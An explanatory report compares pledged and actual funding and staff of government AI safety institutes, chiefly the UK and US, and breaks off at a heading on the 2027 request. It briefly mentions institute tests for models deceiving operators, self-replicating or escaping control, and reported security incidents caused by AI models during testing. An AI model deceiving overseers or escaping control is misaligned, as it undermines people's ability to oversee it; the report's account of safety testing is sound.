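# Funding and staffing of government AI safety institutes compared with what was pledged

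## What an AI safety institute is and what governments promised

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a unit inside one, that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to TIME, both wanted the technical capacity to judge the safety of cutting-edge models themselves. Other governments followed, several of them around the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and some included a sum of money or a staffing plan in the announcement. An institute can receive or spend less than was announced, because ministers or legislators still have to approve the budget, the department above the institute has to pass the money on, and the institute has to find people to hire.

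### What the institutes do

In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington divide the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance, and say that one government body seldom does all three at once. Testing sets the institutes apart from older research agencies. Staff get access to a model, often before the company releases it, and probe it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

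The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, set out plans to test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a weapon, whether a determined user could break its safeguards, whether it manipulates people or treats groups unfairly, and whether it might deceive its operators, copy itself or otherwise escape human control. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025). Its researchers had also built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, run a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and released free testing software that other governments, companies and academics use.

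Work like this needs a great deal of computing time, as well as researchers and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. Some of the support comes as computing time, model access or staff instead of cash. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government promised it priority access to a publicly funded supercomputing programme, and thanked companies and civil society groups that had offered secondees, who are staff lent by another employer that usually keeps paying them. A budget figure therefore leaves out some of an institute's resources.

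Most institutes have no power over the companies whose models they test. Under its founding paper, the UK institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The exception is the EU AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* inquiry (2023) that the Office was the EU's version of the UK institute, but only part of it does comparable work. One of its units is dedicated to safety (Atlantic Council, 2024).

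### Who set one up, and where it sits

| Country or bloc | Body | Founding date | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | CAISSI (US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI) | Announced November 2023, operational early 2024 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce |
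| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Early 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | By May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Announced May 2024, opened November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Announced April 2024, founded November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
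| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
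| European Union | EU AI Office | Early 2024 or May 2024 | European Commission |

Some of these dates are uncertain. CSIS dates the EU AI Office to early 2024, while Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which also supplies the Canadian and French founding dates, gives May 2024. The sources may differ only because one dates the decision to create the office and the other its opening. The American, Korean and Canadian rows show the same gap between decision and opening. This gap matters for funding because the period covered by a multi-year sum may begin before an institute has staff to spend it.

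Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. That looks too high for the source they link, the UK government press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). It covers an agreement between the EU and ten countries, including Britain, to form a network. Besides Britain's, the only institutes it names are those of the United States, Japan and Singapore.

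Membership of that network is a poor guide too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, and its mission statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. Kenya joined even though, as CSIS noted shortly before the launch, the Kenyan government had not made clear whether it would set up an institute. Australia was in the same position. India has an institute but is not a member. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the original ten.

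Britain, Canada, India and Australia placed their institutes in a ministry, the United States and Japan chose a technical agency, and South Korea and Singapore used existing research organisations. The parent body usually receives the money first, so its budget problems also affect the institute. An institute's work can also come under the control of a different body from the one that controls its budget. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a plan under which three senior officials of the US institute would report to White House staff, while the institute remained a unit of the Commerce Department.

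### What the summit texts contain

Neither of the main summit texts contains a sum of money or a number of staff.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the first of these commitments in November 2023, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories committed to developing "relevant public sector capability and scientific research" and to supporting an international network of research on the most advanced systems. The declaration names no institute, and it uses the word "investment" once, in a passage about how fast money is flowing into the technology.

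The Seoul text is more specific about institutes but also omits costs. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed it on 21 May 2024, and the UK government published it as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The leaders commended work to create or expand public institutions, including AI safety institutes, and listed steps that "may include" strengthening one another's testing capacity and setting up shared technical resources. They did not settle who would pay for these steps.

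Two companion texts from Seoul add little. Both appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Declaration, leaders supported efforts "to create or expand" institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, wording that a government with no institute could sign in good faith. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative planned to share good practice and test data through their institutes. The statement's section on innovation recognised a government role in prioritising financial investment and workforce development, but for AI innovation generally rather than for the institutes.

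The closest thing to a funding pledge is a lesser-known document from Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It is the chair's statement of what one session of leaders and companies concluded, not a signed agreement. It records that governments intend to invest in their own ability to test models and study AI safety, "depending on their circumstances". That condition makes it hard to say that any government has failed to follow through. Governments would also explore secondments and exchanges of skilled staff.

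When the Network launched in November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning images, sound and text that AI generates. This money was not for running the institutes.

A government that later gave its institute very little therefore broke no summit commitment. The promises that anyone can test are national ones.

### Four kinds of promise

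The headline sum in a funding announcement often covers several years. Checking whether a government delivered it requires knowing which years it covers and what it is meant to fund, and either detail can be missing. CSIS noted that Canada had pledged C$50 million for its institute over an unspecified period, while Wikipedia gives the period as five years. When the British government outlined an additional £120 million for its institute in October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the amount but not the period. A sum's purpose can also be unclear. Britain's original £100 million went to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became the institute. The Taskforce had other duties, such as finding uses for AI in public services, which stayed with the department when the institute was founded.

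In the same founding paper, ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed that level of public funds. The paper does not state the 2024 to 2025 amount, and the condition lets a later government cut the funding without breaking the promise.

A budget request is the amount a government asks its legislature to approve, and the legislature does not have to grant it. For the 2025 fiscal year, for example, the Biden administration requested an increase of $47.7 million. According to CSIS, the increase was for investing in the US institute and for advancing AI research, standards and testing more broadly, so even full approval by Congress would not have settled the institute's share.

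A useful hiring target includes a number of people and a date, and makes clear whether it counts all staff or only technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers rather than policy and administrative staff. Many staffing figures in circulation are not targets. CSIS expected the safety unit of the EU AI Office to have about 50 staff, based on private conversations. Sarah Munby, the most senior official in the UK department, told the Commons committee in December 2023 that around 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams, but that figure covered the whole department. The AI Security Institute's page of organisational news lists "over 30 technical staff" above items from February 2026, yet the institute had already reported a technical team of more than 30 in May 2024. The figure on the page is more likely to be out of date than a sign that the team stopped growing.

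The last kind of pledge is a promise to set up or support an institute, with no commitment of money or staff. The only way to check it is to see whether the institute exists. Almost everything in the summit texts is of this kind.

### From announcement to spending

When a government announces a headline sum for a new institute, the figure may include money already announced, money for related programmes, or contributions that ministers hope to get from companies and charities. The institute then has less than the headline suggests, even though no money has strictly been lost.

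A total spread over five years funds a much smaller organisation than the same total spread over two. Governments may plan for spending to rise over time, because a new body cannot hire everyone at once. Most of the money then falls in later years, when a different government may be in power. Inflation also lowers the value of a fixed sum over time.

The sum then has to enter a budget. In the UK, the Treasury sets each department a budget, called a settlement, covering one or more years. An institute inside a department competes for that money with everything else the department does, so a tight settlement can leave it short of money even if ministers have praised it in public. In the United States, the president sends Congress a budget request. The institute can lose out before Congress sees the request if the administration asks for less than officials had discussed or folds the institute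 into a larger item.

In systems with a yearly vote, the legislature decides how much money to provide. An appropriation is a law that provides money for a given year. People often confuse it with an authorisation, a US law that permits spending up to an amount but provides no money. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies urged Congress to authorise the US institute. Their letter, as CSIS quotes it, asked for both authorising legislation "and the accompanying necessary resources". Congress can also provide less than requested, or miss its deadline and pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps spending at the previous year's levels. An institute expecting its first large increase then gets last year's amount, and may not learn its budget until much of the year has passed.

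After that the parent body releases the money. Unless the law reserves an amount for the institute, the parent's managers decide how much to pass on, and they may hold some back for shared costs or for other work that has run short. A hiring freeze across the parent can also leave the institute with money for a post it is not allowed to fill. Press reports do not always make clear which stage their figures describe. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US institute was "allocated" $10 million a year. This could mean the amount Congress set aside or the amount the parent passed on, and neither would show what the institute spent.

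An institute's outturn is the amount it spent, as recorded in the accounts after the year ends. Outturn falls short of the budget when recruitment is slow, a computing contract is delayed or money comes too late in the year to use. In many budget systems a department cannot automatically carry unspent money forward, so an institute that spends slowly in its first year may lose the remainder permanently. Outturn can also exceed the original promise, for instance when ministers add money midway.

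Hiring takes time because a post must be approved, advertised and offered to a candidate before anyone starts work. Staff also leave. Some of the delay is specific to this field. Munby told the committee that people with the right expertise have industry ties, and that her department had built a dedicated process for conflicts of interest. The institute's unpaid chair, Ian Hogarth, had agreed to sell all his holdings that overlapped with its work, and Munby went through his portfolio with him line by line.

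### Two formulas

To compare a multi-year announcement with a yearly budget, divide it by its length:

yearly equivalent = headline sum ÷ number of years it covers

To measure how much of a promise a government has kept, compare like periods:

delivered share = money provided or spent in a period ÷ money promised for that period

If a government publishes no year-by-year plan, the money promised for a period is the yearly equivalent multiplied by the number of years in that period.

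Suppose a government announces 60 million over four years, an average of 15 million a year. The promise for the first two years is then 30 million. If the legislature provides 24 million in those two years and the institute spends 18 million, the delivered share is 80 per cent by money provided (24 ÷ 30) and 60 per cent by money spent (18 ÷ 30). Dividing the 18 million by the full 60 million would give 30 per cent, which understates delivery because half the period has yet to run.

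Now suppose the announcement had included a plan for 6 million in the first year, then 12, 18 and 24 million. The total is still 60 million, but the promise for the first two years is only 18 million. The institute has spent exactly that, so its delivered share by spending is 100 per cent. The accounts are the same in both cases, so a low delivered share is a weaker finding when it assumes an even split than when it uses a published plan.

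The same division works for staff, provided both numbers are in the same unit. If the target is 50 and the institute has 40 staff, 10 of them half-time, it has reached 80 per cent of the target by headcount. In full-time equivalents, where two half-time posts count as one, it has 35, or 70 per cent. If five of the full-time staff are secondees paid by other employers, the government is paying for 30 full-time equivalents, or 60 per cent.

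## United Kingdom: from £100 million to a multi-year settlement

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds the institute, and Parliament votes only on the department's totals. The best evidence on whether the institute received what ministers promised therefore comes from DSIT's planning tables, which give a figure for every year from 2025–26 to 2029–30 (British financial years run from April to March). The tables are of little help for 2023–24 and 2024–25, when the government founded the institute and made its longest-lasting funding promise.

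### The first £100 million

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce's job went beyond safety. DSIT wanted it to "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models", according to *Government invests £100m in next generation AI taskforce*, a news item from the IET, a British professional body for engineers.

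By November 2023, when the taskforce became the institute, the UK government was citing the same £100 million as proof that it spent more on AI safety than any other country. That money was originally meant for building and adopting AI as well as for making it safe, and some of it may have paid for the work that stayed with the department when the institute split off.

The institute's founding paper calls the £100 million an "initial" investment and does not divide it by year. It also mentions the taskforce's "2024 to 2025 funding", so the taskforce had money for at least its second financial year. If the £100 million was split equally between 2023–24 and 2024–25, it came to £50 million a year, but this is a rough guide at best because the paper does not make clear whether the 2024–25 money came out of the £100 million.

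How much the government spent is harder still to establish. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum to Parliament, compares the department's research and development (R&D) budgets with its actual spending the year before, and lists the institute's 2024–25 spending as zero. DSIT says the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26" and so had no R&D spending to record.

That date is wrong for the institute itself, which had opened 17 months earlier. DSIT probably meant that the institute first received its own R&D budget in April 2025, in which case its earlier costs are recorded under another heading. They may be in "other DSIT programmes", on which the department spent about £624 million in 2024–25. That category is too broad to show the institute's share, so how much of the first £100 million was delivered is still unknown.

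### A yearly amount until 2030

Ministers promised to repeat the 2024–25 amount each year until 2030, subject to need. The founding paper does not state that amount, and DSIT's later table has a zero for 2024–25, so neither provides a baseline for the promise.

The promise can still be tested against a range of baselines. DSIT plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27, before any of the extra money that ministers announced in October 2026. That keeps the promise if the 2024–25 funding was £60 million or less. If it was £50 million, the institute would get £10 million a year more than ministers promised. If ministers meant to repeat the full £100 million every year, it would get 60 per cent of what they promised. This last reading is the least likely, because the paper describes the £100 million as a starting investment and refers to the 2024–25 funding separately.

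The length of the promise is easier to check. DSIT's plans run to March 2030, which covers the rest of the 2020s.

A Conservative government made this promise, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 had no obligation to keep it. In January 2025 the Treasury minister Spencer Livermore (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the new government was committed to "supporting and growing" the institute, including by making it a statutory body, a separate legal entity created by an Act of Parliament. He did not specify an amount of money or a date.

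### £66 million, then £240 million

For 2025–26, DSIT allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute and described it as continued investment. In late November 2026 the institute's website still listed £66 million "per financial year", together with long-term resourcing commitments. That figure matched only the opening budget for 2025–26, which DSIT raised to £69 million during the year. DSIT published no reason for the 4.5 per cent increase; its memorandum explains only changes of more than 10 per cent.

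The next sum came in the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT had £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for using AI to raise growth and improve public services, and that £240 million of this would go to the institute.

The £240 million could have been a rise or a cut, depending on the number of years:

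- over three years, it is £80 million a year, 21 per cent more than £66 million;
- over four years, it is £60 million a year, 9 per cent less.

Either was plausible, because the Spending Review set resource and capital budgets for different lengths of time. Resource budgets, which pay for day-to-day running costs, run to 2028–29, according to DSIT's (2026) memorandum on the 2026–27 budget. Capital budgets run a year longer. Capital usually means buildings and equipment, but the British government also counts R&D as capital, including the salaries of the people who do it. The institute's money is in the R&D budget, so it follows the four-year timetable.

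In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published year-by-year R&D plans that allocate the institute £60 million in each of the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. A DSIT press release from the same month, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, lists £240 million for the institute. This is the same £240 million announced in June, so adding the two announcements together would double-count it.

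| Financial year | Institute's R&D budget | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | No separate figure; start of the initial £100 million | n/a |
| 2024–25 | Zero in DSIT's table, although the institute was operating | n/a |
| 2025–26 | £66 million at first, £69 million after revision | n/a |
| 2026–27 | £60 million | −£9 million (−13%) |
| 2027–28 | £60 million | None |
| 2028–29 | £60 million | None |
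| 2029–30 | £60 million | None |

The last four rows leave out the additional money that the government announced in October 2026.

The settlement was therefore a cut, although DSIT expected its total R&D budget to grow faster than inflation. Only two of the nine lines in the department's budget table are lower in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. One is the institute's, and the other is Britain's contribution to EU research programmes, which falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is ending. Over the same period, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

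Inflation makes the cut deeper each year. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025–26 prices, a fifth less than the institute's final 2025–26 budget.

DSIT explained in a footnote that the funding reflects planned activity "to maintain current operations". That is less ambitious than Livermore's growth, although DSIT can say that it still supports the institute by keeping its work going. When DSIT reported the 13 per cent decrease to Parliament in May 2026, the only reason it gave was that the figure was in line with the Spending Review settlement. It did not suggest that the institute had failed to meet the condition in the 2023 promise, which was to show a need for the money.

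The share delivered depends on which promise the £60 million is compared with. At the £66 million a year stated on the institute's website, the promise for 2025–26 and 2026–27 is £132 million. DSIT budgeted £129 million for those years, or 98 per cent. Over the five years to 2029–30, the promise would be £330 million and the plans come to £309 million, or 94 per cent. Both percentages are based on money provided or planned, not money spent.

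### A budget that Parliament does not vote on separately

The institute has no line of its own in the budget that Parliament approves. DSIT asked for £15.2 billion in capital for 2026–27, and the £9 million that the institute lost is less than 0.1 per cent of that. The institute's money is presumably in the budget category, or subhead, named "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", which includes AI, broadband and the communications regulator Ofcom and has a capital budget of £451 million.

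Its own figure appears later in the memorandum, in a table of R&D spending that DSIT includes at the request of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. DSIT says the table is for context and is not a firm spending commitment. If the committee had not requested it, readers could not see the cut in the published estimates.

The institute is not on DSIT's list of ring fences for 2026–27, which covers depreciation and financial transactions such as loans and share purchases. A ring fence stops a department from using savings in one budget elsewhere without the Treasury's permission, so the institute's money is easier to move than ring-fenced money. DSIT wants to manage its R&D budget flexibly by shifting funds between years, taking money from programmes that underspend, and spending less on work that is not producing results.

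The same flexibility could help an institute that hires slowly. British departments can agree with the Treasury to carry some unspent money into a later year through a procedure called Budget Exchange. In 2025–26 DSIT used it to move £180 million for EU programmes. If the institute underspent, DSIT could ask to carry that money forward too, but it could also give the money to another programme.

The British figures are weakest on actual spending, or outturn. In the R&D tables of the two memoranda, the only outturn for the institute is the zero for 2024–25. The £69 million for 2025–26 is a final budget, and DSIT warned that its R&D plans were a guide and might not match what it spent. The R&D line may also leave out part of the institute's cost. Staff whose work does not count as research, and shared services such as offices and recruitment, could fall under the department's running costs.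 Computing time on public supercomputers comes through a separate programme.

### The additional £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, at least nominally reversing the cut. AFP linked the package to growing alarm over security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused during testing.

HM Treasury's press release *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing and research, including technical standards. It gives no period for this funding, though it does for other items. For example, the AI Economics Institute, a separate body that studies the effect of AI on jobs and growth, gets £23 million "over the next three years".

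*Budget comments*, a summary of the Budget in the trade magazine Professional Security, repeats the sum without giving the years it covers. So does *Budget Bytes*, a briefing from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

The lack of a stated period matters less for the £120 million than it did for the £240 million, because the new money is additional. If the £60 million a year stays in place, the institute's yearly budget is £60 million plus £120 million divided by the number of years, which is more than £66 million for any period shorter than 20 years. The budget therefore rises over any realistic period, but the size and length of the increase depend on how many years the money covers.

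| Period the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Yearly budget during that period |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years, 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30 million | £90 million |

Three years is a reasonable guess for the funding period, since it matches the period for the AI Economics Institute and would end with the current settlement. If the period is two years, the safety institute would have to return from £120 million a year to £60 million, and would find it hard to keep people hired at the peak.

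If all the money arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million over the four-year settlement, one and a half times what DSIT planned in 2025. Its funding for the five years from 2025–26 would then rise from 94 to 130 per cent of the £66 million a year given on the website.

The calculation assumes that the £120 million is new and that DSIT does not lower the £60 million in response. techUK describes the Budget's AI security and cyber funding as new money, unlike the quantum funding, which it says ministers repackaged. But techUK had asked the Treasury for more money for the institute and counts the result as a win, so it has some interest in presenting the sum as an increase. The only published yearly plans predate the announcement, so they do not show whether DSIT will lower the £60 million. The extra money could first appear in DSIT's revised budget for 2026–27 or in its plans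 for the following year.

The institute's £120 million is only part of the package's AI security funding, which techUK puts at more than £415 million. The largest item is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Other sums go to cyber defence. According to Professional Security, the Budget also includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Some of this work is close to the institute's own, but none of this money is part of its £120 million.

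### Staff numbers without a target

In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government described the taskforce's research team as the institute's initial core and wanted to add people from several disciplines, including more technical experts. It did not say how many or by when, so the institute's growth can be measured but not a shortfall against the plan.

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, put the technical team at more than 30 researchers. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025–26, published in July 2026, put it at over 100 (DSIT, 2026). The team roughly tripled in about two years, most of which came before the budget fell. The institute's website still listed "100+" in November 2026. Hiring may have levelled off under the smaller budget, or the team may have grown without anyone updating the page, since "100+" would still be accurate.

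All three numbers are minimums and cover only technical staff. The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but it does not give their size alongside the technical figure. It is also unclear whether "100 technical staff" means people or full-time equivalents, and whether it includes secondees.

Headcount does not necessarily rise or fall with the budget, either. In 2025–26 the institute had £69 million and at least 100 technical staff, or at most £690,000 for each of them. The budget presumably also covers other staff, grants to outside researchers and contracts. The institute could hire more people on a flat budget by cutting one of these, or lose people on a rising budget if companies offer higher pay. The Treasury again gave no staff number when it described the additional £120 million.

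The San Francisco office is the most concrete expansion the institute has announced, and one of the hardest to track. The AI Security Institute announced it in the same May 2024 report, shortly before the Seoul summit. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so an office there would put staff close to companies whose models they test and whose employees they might recruit. The institute's description on its website in November 2026 mentions neither this office nor one in London, so the omission proves little. DSIT's tables give a single figure for the whole institute, so they don't show whether the office opened or what it cost.

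### What a move would do to the accounts

In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. This is not conclusive evidence, since the £66 million figure on the same page was out of date. But the page had been updated recently enough to name a new director, Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister.

If the government moves the institute to the Prime Minister's Office or the Cabinet Office, the published figures will change in ways that could look like a cut. In June 2025 the government made a transfer in the opposite direction, moving several cyber security teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. Their budgets followed in that year's Supplementary Estimate, and DSIT restated its figures for earlier years as if the teams had always belonged to it. If officials treated the institute in the same way, DSIT would remove the institute's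 £60 million from its current and past figures, and the Cabinet Office would add it to its own. Someone comparing an old DSIT table with a new one could then mistake the £60 million difference for a cut.

The institute's separate figure could also disappear. DSIT's memorandum includes it because the Commons committee that scrutinises DSIT wanted a breakdown of its R&D spending, and the Cabinet Office would not have to provide the same table.

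The statutory status mentioned in Livermore's letter would make the figures easier to follow, because statutory bodies usually publish their own annual accounts, with actual spending and staff numbers. Nearly two years after he wrote, the institute was still reporting through a department.

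## United States: what was requested and what Congress provided

Unlike the British institute, which has a four-year funding settlement, the American institute depends on a new decision by Congress every year. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, both when the Biden administration requested more and when the Trump administration requested no increase. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested about $27 million. At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for that fiscal year, and the institute was running on stopgap funding at roughly its old rate.

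A US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends. The committee figures in the table are totals for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute, because the committees' summaries do not list the institute's funding separately.

| Fiscal year | Requested for the institute | Appropriations committees | Provided to the institute | Delivered share of the request |
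|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing; the request predates the institute | Bills predate the institute | $10 million | n/a |
| 2025 | Part of a $47.7 million increase, share not stated | Bills never became law | $10 million | None of the increase |
| 2026 | No figure | House: $1.28 billion for NIST | Up to $10 million | n/a |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | House: $1.30 billion for NIST; Senate draft: $1.1 billion | Stopgap until 11 December at about the 2026 level | 36 to 41 per cent if the stopgap rate lasts all year |

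The last column compares the money with a request, not a promise, so it measures how far Congress went along with the administration.

### How the money gets to the institute

NIST has to start on each budget more than a year in advance. It sends a proposal to the Commerce Department, which submits its own version to the White House budget office, and the president then sends Congress one request for the whole government. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides, shows three budgets overlapping in March 2026. The executive branch was reviewing NIST's spending plan for 2026, the president had yet to send Congress the 2027 request, and work had begun on the 2028 budget, which will fund the institute's tests of models that probably do not exist yet.

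The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write a bill that funds the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies. They amend and vote on these drafts in sessions called markups. The two chambers then settle their differences and send the result to the president. The amounts in a committee's bill are provisional until the president signs the final version.

The signed law funds NIST through a few large accounts. The institute's money comes from the research account, which received $1,249 million in 2026. About a third of that was for earmarks, which are grants that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. NIST's own laboratory programmes received $843.9 million, of which the agency assigned $56 million to artificial intelligence. The institute is part of that AI programme, and $10 million is 1.2 per cent of the laboratory total.

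Its own figure comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from both chambers set out how they expect agencies to use the money. Congressional staff treat the statement as the record of what Congress decided. For example, the House Science Committee (2026) took the enacted budget of the White House science office from it in a July 2026 briefing paper.

For 2026, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the institute, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the institute $6 million and still followed the instruction. Most retellings leave this out. In an April letter to the leaders of the Appropriations Committee, for example, House members (2026) described the $10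 million as "allocated" to the institute.

After an appropriations law passes, NIST divides its accounts among programmes in a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews. NIST's managers have some freedom in this, but Congress has limited it. Under the 2026 package, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* described it before the final votes, agencies would need congressional approval to cut more than 5 per cent of a programme's staff or funding. That would protect the institute from a large mid-year cut if it counts as its own programme. If the programme is NIST's AI work as a whole, managers could shrink the institute considerably and stay within the limit.

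### Two years at $10 million

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, a month after the 2024 fiscal year had begun, so the president's request for that year could not have included it. The government was then running on a continuing resolution. The institute's first appropriation came from the full-year law that Congress passed in March 2024.

The administration requested a $47.7 million increase for 2025, only part of which was for the institute. Even a quarter of it would have more than doubled the institute's budget. But Congress never passed a regular 2025 bill for the Commerce Department, and the increase lapsed with the bill. Congress instead extended 2024 funding levels through the end of the fiscal year, and NIST's laboratory programmes received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells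 lawmakers* gives the institute's funding as $10 million in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

NIST did not use all its AI money, either. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51.0 million for the AI programme in 2025 but only $38.2 million (75 per cent) in obligations, the sums an agency has committed to salaries, contracts and grants. The institute accounts for about a fifth of the programme, and the submission does not list the institute's obligations separately, so the shortfall could lie entirely in other AI work.

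NIST kept the unused money because its research appropriation, unlike many government budgets, does not expire. The agency planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in 2026, $14 million more than Congress gave it for that year.

### 2026: Congress supplies what the administration left out

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* contains no proposed increases. The Trump administration wanted to cut the laboratory programmes by $125.5 million, or 17 per cent, and to remove 556 posts from them. NIST named AI among the priorities that the cuts would leave room for, but it proposed no amount for the institute, so there is no request to compare with the 2026 appropriation.

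NIST justified the cuts as a way to meet its statutory responsibilities at the lowest cost. No statute required NIST to run an AI safety institute, so this reasoning gave the institute little protection.

The House committee rejected most of the overall cut. The administration requested $831.9 million for NIST as a whole, and in September 2025 the committee voted 34 to 28 to approve a bill with $1.28 billion (Friedman, 2025, *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*). Negotiators from both chambers published their agreement in January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. The final total for NIST was $1.85 billion.

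That total makes 2026 look better for NIST than it was because it includes $663 million in earmarks, which Congress had not funded in 2025. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million from 2025. NIST planned to protect AI and a few other priority fields and spread the cut over the rest of its work, according to Gates and Szakal, so the institute fared better than most of the agency.

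According to MeriTalk, Congress also directed NIST in the agreement to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, along with foreign models. The institute had no more money than the year before to do this work.

In its 2027 submission, NIST gives the institute an "existing base" of $11 million, slightly above Congress's ceiling of $10 million. NIST does not explain the difference, but inflation may account for part of it. The agency raised the starting point for its whole AI programme by $947,000 before adding any new money for 2027, and if it credited all of that to the institute, $10 million would become $10.9 million.

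### A $10 million loan

The institute has also received a loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help federal agencies update their technology.

NIST's accounts are consistent with this, although they do not name the institute. They record two transfers from GSA for "IT modernization", $5.7 million in 2024 and $4.3 million in 2025, which total $10 million. NIST listed the 2024 payment as still uncommitted at the end of that fiscal year, so the institute must have spent the loan in 2025 or later.

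Estimates that put the institute's 2026 budget at about $15 million probably include part of this loan. If spread evenly over 2025 and 2026, the loan would add $5 million a year to the institute's $10 million annual appropriation. The $15 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what the institute could spend in 2026, but it is higher than what the government provided that year, because NIST lists no transfer from GSA for 2026. Over the three years, the institute had $30 million in appropriations and $10 million from the fund, an average of $13.3 million a year.

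NIST also has to repay at least some of the loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, as reporting that GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new loans in February 2024 and began to favour full repayment in May 2025. If the 2024 rule covered this loan, NIST owes at least $5 million, which would come out of a later budget.

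A second loan of that size would be hard to get. Congress put $5 million of new money into the fund for 2026, and both the House and Senate bills for 2027 would do the same, so the institute's $10 million equals two years of the fund's new appropriations for the entire government. The fund also relies on short-term extensions of its legal authority, most recently in the September 2026 stopgap (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

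### The 2027 request

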